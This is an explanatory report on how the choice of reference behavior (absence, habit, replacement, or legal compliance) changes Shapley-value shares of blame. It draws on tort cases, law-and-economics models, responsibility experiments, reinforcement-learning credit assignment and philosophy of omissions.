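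Ben Bornemann, a practitioner whom Napel and Welter quote, thinks the necessary data will almost always be "exceedingly difficult or downright impossible to obtain". Napel and Welter's fallback is to ask only whether each partial cartel would have raised the price significantly. For product 1, only cartels that include both firm 1 and firm 2 would have done so, which gives shares of 50%, 50% and zero. In simulations with four firms, the method's total error stayed below 20% of the damages. But the simulations used the table of yes-or-no answers that came closest to the correct shares, and a court could not know which table that was.

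In Napel and Welter's reference behavior, a firm is absent from the cartel agreement and also complies with the law. Absence and compliance coincide for cartels because joining was the wrongful act, but they differ for a hospital or a factory, which can be present and still behave properly.

### The case for absence

The main advantage of absence is that a court can fill in the table before deciding who did wrong. This matters most under strict liability, where someone who runs a dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes even if they took every precaution. If the reference were careful conduct, a careful operator's share would be zero, and there might be nothing to divide even though the law requires someone to pay. The economist Bruno Deffains describes the French rule for such cases in a preface to Ferey and Dehez's paper. If none of the parties was at fault, they contribute according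 to their causal roles, or equally if those roles cannot be determined.

Absence also suits the division of costs, where usually no one has done anything wrong. Suppose a water pipe would cost one town £10 million and another £8 million, while a shared pipe costs £12 million. Under the Shapley value, the first town pays £7 million and the second pays £5 million. The absence of either town has a clear meaning here because an engineer can estimate the cost of the pipe that the other would have needed alone.

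For harms, the claim that using absence as the reference requires no judgment of wrongdoing is only partly true of Ferey and Dehez's method. They count only wrongdoers as contributors, which excludes the train operator. A court could instead include the operator and account for fault afterwards with a weighted Shapley value, like the one that matches the judges' 75–25 split in *Webb*. If the operator's weight is zero and the other three have equal weights, its 7/12 share goes to them, and their shares return to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

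Weights cannot correct for conduct that was only partly wrongful, because weighted shares still add up to the whole harm. No choice of weights for Lando and Schweizer's firms can remove the 400 that their permitted emissions would have caused, so excluding it requires a different reference.

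## Usual behavior and replacement by someone else

We can compare a contributor's conduct with ordinary conduct instead of imagining the contributor absent. Ordinary conduct can mean what the contributor usually does, what others in its position usually do, or what its replacement would have done. These three comparisons are easy to confuse, and they give very different shares of blame.

Suppose people are driving the two cars at the icy junction, and the driver of car 1 works for a delivery firm. This driver brakes there one time in ten, the colleague who would otherwise have covered the shift brakes five times in ten, and the typical driver brakes nine times in ten. The reference for car 2 is always the typical driver.

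| Reference for car 1 | r₁ | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This driver's own habit | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Drivers in general | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| The colleague | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The driver's own habit almost clears car 1. It also raises car 2's share by half compared with the middle row.

### Comparing an act with the same agent's habits

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) develops the first comparison for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program may take a hundred actions before it receives a reward, and it has to work out which actions led to it. The contributors in this game are one agent's successive actions rather than several agents, but the reference plays the same role.

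Their method starts from a record of an episode and picks a group of steps to change. A simulation then replays the episode from the beginning. At each step in the group, it draws a new action from a baseline policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At every other step, it repeats the recorded action if the situation still matches the record. If earlier changes have led to a different situation, it draws an action from the agent's own policy. It likewise reuses a recorded chance outcome only when both the situation and the action match the record. The value of the group is the recorded reward minus the simulated reward.

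Li and colleagues list three options for the baseline policy: choosing among all actions with equal probability, following some fixed reference policy, or using the agent's own policy. They call the last the self-baseline and use it throughout training. This baseline shows whether the particular action mattered, compared with what the same agent typically does.

In one of their examples, which has a single step, a coin flip pays 0 or 100 and the agent's choice adds 0 or 1. If an agent chooses to add 1 with probability p, its average credit under the self-baseline when it does so is 1 − p (this report's calculation). An agent that rarely adds 1 might get 0.9 for doing so, and one that nearly always adds 1 might get 0.1. The coin doesn't affect the credit because it falls the same way in the replay.

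This pattern illustrates a requirement that Li and colleagues call causal normality. An action should get more credit if the baseline behavior was more likely to be a different action with a worse result. For harms, this means a driver gets more blame for driving on where the baseline behavior is usually to brake. This resembles how abnormality affects people's causal judgments.

They also require zero credit for actions that make no difference, nonzero credit for actions that do, and more credit for larger effects. They offer a proof that their values meet all four requirements, but the step for nonzero credit looks incomplete because it assumes that a weighted sum with one nonzero term cannot be zero. For example, a contributor that adds 10 to the harm in one order and removes 10 in the other has a share of zero.

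Their comparison of baselines uses a small grid in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The best route takes 13 steps. With the random baseline, credit is nearly even across the steps because success requires every one of them, but it tapers off after the door opens, when a random agent becomes increasingly likely to reach the goal by luck.

Another baseline heads straight for the goal and ignores walls. It would have taken the right steps after the door anyway, so those steps get about zero credit. The credit is split equally among picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that this baseline would not have made. The actions and the outcome are the same under both baselines.

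Li and colleagues did not include the self-baseline in this comparison. If they had, all 13 steps would get zero for an agent that always takes this route, because every replay would be identical to the record.

### The habitual offender

When the reference is a person's usual behavior, a surgeon who never makes a mistake gets no credit for saving a patient. Likewise, if the driver of car 1 never brakes, r₁ = 1 and car 1's share of the blame for every crash is zero. This also creates a bad incentive, because a driver can reduce the blame for future crashes by driving recklessly more often now.

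Defenders of the self-baseline can reply that it measures the act rather than the agent. If Car 1's driver brakes half the time, the car's share is positive when the driver keeps going and negative when the driver brakes, and the shares average to zero over many crossings. Li and colleagues derive an expected total of zero for an agent with the best possible policy. But the same subtraction gives zero for any policy, however bad, because it compares the agent with its own usual behavior.

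This is not a problem for a program that is learning, because it has to identify which of its actions turned out better than its usual ones so that it can take them more often. In one test, the program had to choose between a branch that rewarded skill and one that rewarded luck. Li and colleagues' method outperformed all ten other methods when the rewards were moderately noisy, though several matched or beat it when there was no noise.

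An accident investigator may similarly ask why a driver who had crossed the junction safely a thousand times crashed this time. But a court deciding who should pay cannot take the driver's habit as given, since the habit itself may have been wrong.

A model that Lagnado, Tenenbaum and colleagues published in 2014 has the same limitation. It compares what an observer expected of someone before an act with what the observer expects after seeing it, and predicts blame if the expectation has worsened. It therefore predicts a lot of blame for a first offense and almost none for a hundredth.

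### What others in the same position do

If the driver is compared with other drivers who behave better, a bad record no longer reduces the driver's blame. But if nobody brakes at the junction, r₁ and r₂ are both 1 and there is no blame to divide. Firms in an industry where every firm pollutes equally would escape blame in the same way.

Replacing a driver with someone else also requires choosing a comparison group, because all drivers, drivers in snow and delivery drivers who are running late may brake at different rates. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) addresses a similar choice in explaining a model's predictions. Its method sorts the training data into clusters of similar cases and compares the case at hand with one cluster instead of the whole dataset. Using more similar cases can make the comparison fairer, but if the group includes only drivers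 with the same bad habit, the habitual offender again escapes blame.

Once we have chosen the group, the reference can be either one typical behavior or an average over everything the group's members do. The choice makes little difference for the two cars. If we change car 1's reference from the full mix of drivers to braking, which is what most drivers do, and keep car 2's reference the same, car 1's share of the blame rises from 0.59 to about 0.66.

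The choice matters more when harm rises faster than emissions. Lando and Schweizer's firms emit 15 and 25 units, and the harm is the square of the total. Suppose that half of all similar firms emit nothing and half emit 20, independently of each other. The average firm emits 10, although no firm actually does. The first two rows repeat earlier results, and the others are new calculations:

| Reference for A | Reference for B | A's share | B's share |
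|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 300 | 900 |
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 20 | 900 | 300 |
| 20 | 0 | −300 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 20 | −400 | 400 |
| Average of the four combinations of 0 and 20 | | 200 | 800 |

Both firms bear less of the harm when we average over all four combinations than when we use 10 as the reference for each. Variable emissions do more harm than steady emissions with the same mean, so averaging raises the harm in the reference case and leaves less to attribute to the firms. A's share also varies widely around the average, from −400 to 900, depending on which firms we compare.

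Researchers who explain model predictions have long had to choose a reference, which they call a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi's Baseline Shapley uses a single baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several candidates, including all zeros and the average of each input. Because a neutral baseline may not exist, researchers often use a distribution of baselines instead.

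A single baseline is the easiest to understand, according to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, which cites Google's advice to use one only when there is an "informative reference" value. It also takes little compute, because it needs only one model run for each group of inputs. But *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a neutral reference is rare in tabular data. Using a distribution avoids having to pick one point, but someone must still decide whose behavior to include.

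For harms, a legal emission limit might be an informative reference. Average emissions are much less informative when each firm emits either 0 or 20.

### Filling the role with someone else

Using a replacement as the reference avoids the odd result of using absence, where Mrs. Webb's hospital earned a credit because leaving her untreated would have been worse. Suppose another hospital would have treated her, with a 0.3 chance of giving the same bad advice. The first hospital's share is then about £39,203, and the bank's is £126,750. The hospital pays less than the £56,004 it owed when the reference was competent treatment, and the bank pays the difference.

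Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested whether people take replacements into account when they judge responsibility. Their participants read about villages where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. If the carpenter who helped had said no, the village would have asked its other carpenters one by one. Let pᵢ be the probability that the i-th of these would have agreed. The probability of finding a replacement is then

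replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With three possible replacements, replaceability is 0.98 if each would have agreed with probability 0.75, and 0.58 if each would have agreed with probability 0.25. The model predicts that people will hold the carpenter less responsible as replaceability rises. It assumes that the blacksmith and the tailor still help, so it changes one contributor at a time and does not average over orders.

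Each of the three experiments had 100 participants. Half judged craftspeople, and the other half judged gears in a machine that needed one gear of each of three colors. The ship or machine always succeeded, and participants rated each contributor's responsibility from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, each contributor had between zero and three possible replacements. Ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement made the biggest difference. The replacement model fit 32 of the 50 participants who judged people, and 37 of the 50 who judged gears, better than a model in which equal contributions earn equal responsibility. One participant in the minority wrote that the ship needs all three professions, so all three share the success equally.

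People could also have produced these results by just counting replacements. The second experiment therefore varied how busy the replacement craftspeople were and how brittle the replacement gears were. A craftsperson with four replacements who were likely to be free got an average rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 when all four were likely to be busy. Still, the equal-contribution model best fit about a third of participants.

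The third experiment, with Stanford undergraduates, also varied how likely the actual contributor had been to help. The rival model, counterfactual potency, multiplies the probability that the contributor would have been unavailable by the probability that nobody could have stepped in. It predicts less responsibility for a contributor who was always likely to help.

The correlations below compare each model's predictions with the average ratings.

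| Experiment | Replacement model, people | Replacement model, gears | Rival model | Rival, people | Rival, gears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | Equal contributions | – | – |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.92 | Replacements all equally available | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.98 | Counterfactual potency | 0.63 | 0.12 |

The equal-contribution model predicts the same rating for everyone, so its correlation is undefined. In the third experiment, an extra term for the contributor's own availability helped the replacement model fit the data, since the term could either raise or lower responsibility as needed.

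That term bears on the self-baseline, which would give gears less responsibility for working if they were likely to work. Such gears clearly got more responsibility. For people, the effect was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest that participants made other inferences from availability, for example that a busy carpenter had put less effort into the ship.

High correlations do not mean that people use replacement as the reference in a harm game. In the first experiment, the best-fitting probability that another craftsperson would have helped was 0.4. With three possible replacements, the probability that losing the original contributor would have left the village without the ship was therefore only 0.22. Yet the fitted equation gives this contributor a rating of about 66, compared with 88 for a contributor with no replacement.

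The Shapley value would separate the contributors much more than the equation does. If the tailor has one possible replacement and the carpenter and blacksmith have three each, the shares are 0.48 for the tailor and 0.14 for each of the others (a new calculation). The equation predicts ratings of about 77 for the tailor and 66 for each of the others. People seem to hold contributors somewhat less responsible when they are easier to replace, but the ratings are far from proportional to the difference each contributor made.

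### "Someone else would have done it"

Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad outcomes, though they did not test any. They base this partly on an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which more participants accepted money to have a mouse killed when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result, but after running additional treatments, they attributed it to repeated play instead of the market. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that replaceability reduces blame.

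Another problem with replaceability as an excuse is that every contributor may be able to offer it. Suppose it takes two guards to evict a family unlawfully, and their employer has one willing substitute on call. If only one guard refuses, the substitute steps in and the eviction goes ahead, so each guard can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing. But if both refuse, the substitute cannot replace them both, and the family keeps its home. The Shapley value gives each guard half the blame, as it did for the two campers.

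*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses "responsibility gap" for outcomes that no single agent could have prevented. The eviction fits this description if we consider each guard individually, although the guards could have stopped it together.

The excuse can also fail when everyone has their own substitute. Suppose a harm needs ten people, and each has a separate substitute who would step in with probability 0.9. If one person refused, the probability of preventing the harm would be only 0.1. If all ten refused, it would be 0.65, because the harm would occur only if all ten substitutes stepped in. Dividing 0.65 equally gives each person a share of 0.065.

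If substitutes are certain to be available for all contributors at once, the excuse that someone else would have done it clears everyone. With two substitutes available, both guards have a share of zero, even though the family has lost its home. If we add the employer as a contributor and use not ordering the eviction as the employer's reference behavior, all of the blame moves to the employer. That seems right about the employer, but the willingness of others to do the same wrong still clears the two guards who carried out the eviction.

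People may not accept the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway when the act is clearly wrong. An early version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that participants did not use this excuse when a social norm classed the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise have done so. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) concludes more cautiously that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the effect of the excuse.

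## Compliance with a norm as the reference

Under the compliance reference, the two guards who evicted the family can't excuse themselves by saying that substitutes would have done it anyway. If everyone had complied with the law, the substitutes would also have refused, and the family would have kept its home. Each guard therefore bears half the blame.

Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, has the longest experience with this reference.

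### Two tests for a speeding driver

Lando and Schweizer quote an example from the *Restatement*. Ken drives at 57 miles per hour where the limit is 50 and hits Melanie, a pedestrian. He is liable for speeding only if he would have missed her, or hurt her less, at 50. Suppose her injuries cost $100,000 and would have cost $70,000 at the lower speed. Under the due-care form of the but-for test (the care-based test), he owes $30,000. Under the no-activity form (the activity-based test), which compares the outcome with what would have happened if he had stayed at home, he owes $100,000.

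The care-based test is the usual one. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* explains that, in many legal systems, a motorist is liable for an injury only if her negligence caused it. Causing the injury while driving negligently is not enough.

The care-based test applies the compliance reference to one contributor. The activity-based test is a hybrid because it uses the norm to decide whether Ken pays, but uses his absence as the reference for how much. If he had hit Melanie at 50, he would have owed nothing under either test.

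An example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, which Lando and Schweizer also use, shows the appeal of the care-based test. A cricket ground needs a ten-foot wall, but its owner builds a nine-foot one. A ball then flies over at a height of more than ten feet and does damage. The owner was careless, but the missing foot of wall would not have stopped the ball. The owner has to pay under the activity-based test but not under the care-based test, which therefore satisfies Feinberg's condition that the faulty aspect of an act must be relevant to the harm.

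### When nobody can prove what care would have prevented

The care-based test requires evidence of what would have happened if the contributor had taken care. Carter Newell's *The ‘but for’ test of causation in Australian law*, an overview by a law firm, describes a shooting at a restaurant that had no security guards. The restaurant had arguably been careless, but the victims lost their case because no evidence showed that a guard would have prevented the attack.

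The economist Steven Shavell thinks such failures of proof weaken the incentive to be careful. His paper *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability* (2024) proposes the activity-based test as a replacement. Under this test, a victim of a speeding driver would need to show only that the accident would not have happened if the driver had not been driving.

His model has three situations. In a safe one, no harm occurs. In a risky one, harm occurs unless the driver takes care. In a dangerous one, harm occurs even if the driver takes care. Suppose the risky situation has a 1% chance of arising in a given year and the dangerous one 3%, the harm is $100,000, and careful driving costs the driver $500 in lost time. Care is worthwhile because it prevents an expected harm of $1,000.

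Under the care-based test, a careless driver is liable only in the risky situation and expects to pay $1,000. Under the activity-based test, the driver is also liable in the dangerous situation and expects to pay $4,000. Both amounts exceed $500, so both tests make the driver careful if every victim who should win does.

But suppose only 30% of victims win. The expected bill falls to $300 under the care-based test and $1,200 under the activity-based test, and only the activity-based test still makes care the cheaper choice. With these figures, the care-based test makes care cheaper if victims win more than 50% of the time, and the activity-based test does so if they win more than 12.5% of the time. Shavell's model uses the same success rate for both tests. If victims also find it harder to prove their case under the care-based test, as Shavell argues, the real gap between the tests is wider.

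The activity-based test also has a drawback, because liability jumps as soon as someone exceeds the norm. If the norm is 50 miles per hour, a driver at 50 pays nothing, while a driver at 51 pays for the entire accident. Under the care-based test, the driver at 51 would pay only for the harm that the last mile per hour added. Under the activity-based test, people who are unsure where a court will draw the line would therefore have a strong reason to be far more careful than the law requires, or to give up a useful activity.

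It is also a poor measure of blame. Of the $100,000 Ken would owe, $70,000 is for harm his speeding did not cause. Charging him the extra $70,000 may deter other drivers whom the courts would never catch. That is a reason to make him pay more, but it doesn't make his speeding more harmful. A court could set the shares by the care-based test and add a separate penalty.

### An imprisonment that would have happened anyway

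Using compliance as the reference can also reduce a serious loss to nothing, as in the High Court of Australia's *Lewis v Australian Capital Territory* (2020). Steven Lewis was allowed to serve a 12-month prison sentence at weekends, but he failed to report three times. The board that supervised such sentences sent him to full-time detention without giving him a fair opportunity to attend the hearing. Its decision was therefore invalid, and the 82 days he spent in prison were unlawful. But the law required the board to order full-time detention after two failures to report, so he would have been imprisoned even if it had complied.

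Lewis argued that his imprisonment should be compared with not being in prison at all. The trial judge had valued the loss on that basis at A$100,000. The High Court unanimously left him with nominal damages, a token sum that marks the infringement of a right, because the board would have had to imprison him for the same period if it had acted lawfully.

The judges reached this result for different reasons. Justice Edelman removed only the wrongful act, the board's invalid decision, and asked whether the same imprisonment would lawfully have followed. He thought Lewis's comparison assumed the answer because it removed everything needed for the imprisonment, lawful or not. Justice Gageler assumed that everyone with the power to contribute to the detention had acted strictly according to law. This is a compliance reference for the whole profile, including the board and the prison authority.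 Under it, Lewis is still imprisoned for 82 days, so the attributable harm is zero. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Keane thought the comparison unnecessary, because the sentence had already qualified Lewis's right to liberty so heavily that he had lost nothing real.

Gageler's version has the advantage of specifying what to assume about other people's behavior. He reasoned that the law would be absurd if someone who had unlawfully locked up a prisoner could avoid paying because someone else would have unlawfully locked the prisoner up anyway.

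One worry is that officials who skip a fair hearing can always say that it would have ended the same way. Lewis objected that courts would almost never award substantial damages for false imprisonment, and he cited the English case *Parker*. In that case, an officer who knew the evidence against a suspect got stuck in traffic, and a colleague who did not know it made the arrest instead. The English Court of Appeal asked what would have happened if the police had understood what the law required, and it awarded nominal damages. Edelman rejected that question and would have asked whether, without the colleague's wrongful act, someone would in fact have made a lawful arrest.

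Lewis's board had a duty to imprison him, whereas the police had only a power to arrest Parker. A norm that requires one particular act fixes the reference behavior, but a power leaves open whether the contributor would have used it. Blashki (2021), in *‘What World Are We Imagining?’*, finds the same point in *Berry v CCL Secure*, which the High Court decided on the same day as Lewis's case. A company had used deception to get out of an agreement with its sales agents. It had to pay because, although it could have ended the agreement lawfully, it would not have done so.

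Even where there is a duty, a contributor who did wrong gets a zero in the harm game if the wrong left the measured harm unchanged. The High Court kept other remedies for such wrongs, including exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct.

### More than one way to comply

When we imagine a wrongful act away, we still have to decide what happened instead. Blashki quotes a puzzle from the philosopher Michael Moore in which a defendant negligently destroys a life preserver and a sailor later drowns because there isn't one. We can imagine that the life preserver was intact, that heavy seas destroyed it, or that the defendant had already pushed the sailor overboard. A compliance reference excludes the last of these, but it doesn't determine which lawful act to imagine when several would have led to different outcomes.

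Gilboa (2019), in *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases*, calls this problem causal underdetermination. The paper cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, in which a hotel pool had neither a lifeguard nor a warning sign, though either would have met the hotel's duty. Suppose a guest who drowned would still have drowned with probability 0.6 if the hotel had posted a sign, and with probability 0.2 if it had hired a lifeguard. The chance that the hotel's negligence made the difference is then 0.4 if the reference is posting a sign and 0.8 if it is hiring a lifeguard. Civil liability requires a chance above 0.5, so the hotel is not liable under the first reference and fully liable under the second.

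Gilboa argues that courts treat such contradictions as a failure to prove causation. Defendants can therefore wait until after the accident to name whichever precaution would have been least effective. One solution Gilboa proposes is to average over the reasonable options, which here gives 1 − ½(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.6, enough for liability.

Another answer is the option this defendant would have chosen. Teng (2026), in *Loss Counterfactuals*, defends this as the general rule in private law. The comparison should be with what would have happened without the wrong, as far as the parties can prove it. Teng calls a comparison "curated" when a legal rule prescribes it instead, and thinks each curated comparison needs its own justification. In *Robbins v Bexley*, an English council had neglected its poplar trees. Its record showed that when it did prune them, it pruned more than the law required, so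 the court used that heavier pruning as the comparison.

Michael Pratt, whose "obedient defendant" Teng discusses, objects that no evidence about the actual world can show which lawful path a person would have taken, because that person took none of them. He concludes that the path must be chosen on the basis of a legal principle. Teng replies that courts deal in probabilities, and that a judge who can decide what two people said in an unrecorded conversation can also decide what a council with a long record of pruning would have done.

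Other rules use the least that the defendant could lawfully have done as the reference. The British judge Lord Leggatt would change the defendant's conduct only as much as compliance requires, so a motorist who drove at 40 in a 30 zone is imagined driving at 30, not 29. Contract law often applies a similar rule. If a landlord wrongly ends a lease after five years and could have ended it lawfully after seven, the tenant recovers for two years, even if the landlord would probably have let the lease run for ten. Teng would keep such rules only as starting assumptions that evidence can displace.

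The table applies these rules to the hotel. The last row supposes that the hotel would have chosen the sign nine times in ten.

| Lawful conduct used as the reference | Chance of drowning | Hotel's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Lifeguard | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Equal chance of either | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| What this hotel would probably have done | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The last row uses the contributor's usual behavior as the reference but excludes unlawful options. This solves the problem of the habitual offender, since a driver who always speeds is still compared with one who keeps to the limit. Lawful habits still affect the result, so a council that has always pruned generously can owe more for one lapse than a council that has always done the minimum, which seems hard on the generous one. This may be acceptable for compensation, because the victim lost the benefit of the generous pruning.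 For blame, the minimum the norm required seems the better reference, unless the contributor could have chosen among very different precautions, as the hotel could. In that case it is more honest to report the range.

### Other people's wrongs, and everything else

The reference must also specify the rest of the imagined world. Jane Stapleton's "normal expectancies", another proposal that Teng cites, put the claimant where they would have been if the defendant had not acted wrongfully. "Normal" describes the claimant's likely prospects, which either side can dispute with evidence. In this imagined world, the defendant complies with a norm and the claimant's prospects follow the usual course of events.

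Courts don't use the usual course of events as the reference when it includes someone else's wrong. In *Baker v Willoughby*, a careless driver injured a man's leg. An armed robber later shot the same leg, and doctors had to amputate it. The driver could not reduce the damages he owed by pointing out that the man would have lost the leg anyway. In *Jobling*, an injured worker later developed an unrelated disease that would have ended his working life, and the court did reduce the damages his employer owed. The distinction makes sense if the reference assumes that everyone complies with their duties, because that assumption rules out the shooting but not the disease.

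Courts also hold the norm fixed. In *Hemmati*, the British government had detained people unlawfully and argued that it would have changed the law to permit their detention if it had known this. The UK Supreme Court refused to consider the argument. Accepting it would have allowed contributors with the power to rewrite a norm to clear themselves of breaking it.

### When everyone is careless

The choice of test also affects how careful people are before any harm occurs. With several injurers, the care-based test can fail even when courts enforce it perfectly.

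Lando and Schweizer give an example with two firms beside a river. If both pollute, 100 fish die. If only one does, 70 die, and if neither does, none die. Each fish is worth 1, and each firm can avoid polluting at a cost of 49. It is best for both to avoid polluting, which costs 98 in total and saves fish worth 100.

If both firms pollute, the care-based but-for test attributes only 30 fish deaths to each, because 70 fish would have died even if that firm alone had taken care. With due care as the reference, the Shapley value attributes 50 deaths to each firm, which is the average of these 30 and the 70 that a firm adds when it is the first to switch from due care to polluting.

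| Cost to firm A | If B takes care | If B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 49 | 49 |
| A pollutes, but-for test | 70 | 30 |
| A pollutes, Shapley value | 70 | 50 |

Under the but-for test, each firm does best by copying the other. Both taking care and both polluting are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone. Shavell showed in 1980 that an equilibrium in which everyone takes due care always exists, and many economists concluded that courts need no special rule for overdetermined harms. Lando and Schweizer drew attention to the second equilibrium, in which both firms pollute, each pays 30, and the owner of the fish bears the remaining 40. Under the Shapley value, taking care is cheaper for A whatever B does, so this equilibrium disappears.

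The result holds in general, even though the margin in the table is only 1. Suppose that careful injurers pay no damages and that careless ones together pay at least the attributable harm. In any equilibrium, each injurer's spending on care plus damages is no more than the cost of due care, because otherwise they would switch to due care. Adding these amounts across all injurers shows that their spending on care plus the attributable harm cannot exceed the total cost of due care, so the outcome cannot be worse for society than everyone taking due care.

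The Shapley value meets both conditions when due care is the reference. The but-for test fails the second condition in the fish example, where it collects 60 out of 100. The but-for test does give adequate incentives when each injurer's carelessness makes the other's more harmful, as with the two firms whose harm was the square of their emissions.

*Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928) is a real case with the same structure as the fish example. A company rented out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The court did not treat the company as a cause, because good brakes would have made no difference to a driver who never used them. If we instead take as the reference that both parties meet their duties, the company to supply working brakes and the driver to use them, either breach alone is enough for the accident and each party bears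 half.

The bad equilibrium matters less when accidents are rare and independent. Lando and Schweizer point out that two careless acts then seldom coincide, so each injurer mostly faces the full cost of its own carelessness. The equilibrium matters more for steady pollution, where firms can see what their neighbors do. Lando and Schweizer also assume in their proof that the injurers act at the same time. If one acts first, the second's duty may depend on what the first did.

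The NESS test is another remedy besides the Shapley value. It counts an act as a cause if the act is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The test counts both firms as causes of the fish deaths and restores the incentive to take care, but it does not measure how much each firm contributed. The two methods can give opposite results. In another of Lando and Schweizer's examples, a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse carelessly forgets to give it. The patient lives but gets worse for lack of treatment, which is a harm of 1, where death would have been a harm of 10.

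| Who fails in their duty | Harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Doctor only | 10 |
| Nurse only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The doctor's Shapley share is 5 and the nurse's is −4. Lando and Schweizer do not allow negative payments or total payments above the actual harm, so the doctor pays 1 and the nurse pays nothing. Under the NESS test, the nurse is liable for the setback and the doctor is not, because the patient never took the drug. The Shapley result seems more reasonable in the doctor's case, because the doctor's mistake was far more dangerous. The nurse's negative share is harder to accept as a measure of blame, since forgetting the drug saved a life only by luck.

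### Harm that remains when everyone complies

No contributor is blamed for the harm that would remain if everyone complied, such as the 400 from the two firms' permitted emissions. Similarly, Shavell's careful driver is not blamed for an expected harm of $3,000 a year, because a 3% annual chance of a $100,000 accident remains however carefully they drive.

Leaving this harm with the victims may be right. If driving is worth $10,000 a year to the driver, it is worth more than the $3,500 total of care ($500) and remaining harm ($3,000), and a society that wants people to drive has to accept some accidents. But if driving is worth only $1,000, the driver will still drive, since careful drivers pay no damages, and society as a whole would be better off if they didn't. Shavell proves that this can happen under both tests. The norm is at fault because it covers how people drive but not whether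 they drive. A harm game with the norm as its reference cannot reveal this fault, because the driver's share is zero in both cases.

In *Lewis*, Justice Gordon traced the harm to the statute that required the imprisonment. A harm game can also assign blame to whoever made the norm, but only if the norm-maker is a contributor with a norm of its own. In the lake example, the permits allowed each plant 3 units and the fish died at 8. Suppose the regulator had a duty to allow no more than 2 units each, and that plants 2 and 3 emit whatever their permits allow. The regulator's lax permits kill the fish even if plant 1 obeys them, because the total is 9. Plant 1's 4 units kill the fish even under strict permits, because the total is 8. The regulator and plant 1 therefore each bear half the blame, whereas plant 1 bore none when the lax permits were the reference.

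## Theories on which causes are departures from norms

Courts apply a norm when they compare a defendant with someone who took care. Some philosophers think people already rely on norms when they decide what counts as a cause. On their view, a cause is a departure from what is normal, and the normal state of affairs plays much the same role as the reference behavior in a harm game. Their best evidence comes from omissions, where harm happens because someone did nothing.

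### The plant that nobody watered

Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, uses this case to show that the but-for test counts too many omissions as causes. The plant would have lived if Barry had watered it, but it would also have lived if anyone else had, including Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice. Yet only Barry's failure seems to have caused the death.

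One response is that Carlos's omission was a cause too. David Lewis suggested that such statements are true but usually not worth making. McGrath replies that Alice would sincerely deny that Carlos caused the death, rather than just not mention him. Another response is that omissions never cause anything. Helen Beebee argued that they only help to explain events, and that people confuse explaining with causing. But on her account of explanation, Carlos's omission explains the death just as Barry's does, so her account doesn't explain the difference between them.

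McGrath argues that Barry doesn't differ from Carlos merely because he was more likely to water the plant. In McGrath's example, Larry promises to water plants because he wants to see them die. Larry was never likely to water the plant, but his failure to do so would still have caused its death. Moral duty is too narrow a test, since an alarm clock has no duties but can make someone late by failing to ring.

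McGrath therefore defines "normal" broadly, as what a thing is supposed to do by some standard that applies to it. People are supposed to keep promises, alarm clocks to ring and hearts to pump blood. An omission counts as a cause if the missing act would have prevented the outcome and was the normal way to prevent it by at least one such standard. *Absence and Abnormality* also includes local customs among these standards, so on its account a man's not wearing a yarmulke in a synagogue can cause shock. Larry's lying is normal by the standard of his own habits, but it still breaks the standard for promises, so he doesn't escape as a habitual offender does when the reference is usual behavior.

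Harm games need a norm here for the same reason. Suppose a thousand people, including Barry and Carlos, could have watered the plant. With absence as the reference, nobody has a share of the blame, because absent people don't water plants either. If the reference for all of them is watering it, the plant dies only when the last of the thousand switches to not watering, so Barry and Carlos each bear a thousandth of the blame. With compliance as the reference, Barry waters the plant and Carlos does not. Carlos's behavior matches his reference, and Barry bears all the blame.

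People's judgments follow the last of these. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe 2009) describes an experiment about a factory where Lauren is supposed to oil the machines and Jane is not. Neither does, and a machine breaks down. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave an average rating of 3.34 to the statement that Lauren caused the breakdown, and 0.37 to the same statement about Jane.

### Sparks, oxygen and missing pens

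Norms also seem to matter when every candidate cause is something that happened. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but people usually say that the spark caused the fire and treat the oxygen as a background condition. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained this by saying that we call abnormal conditions causes and take normal ones for granted. Which conditions are normal depends on the setting. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) point out in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that we would be willing to call oxygen a cause if a fire broke out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains none.

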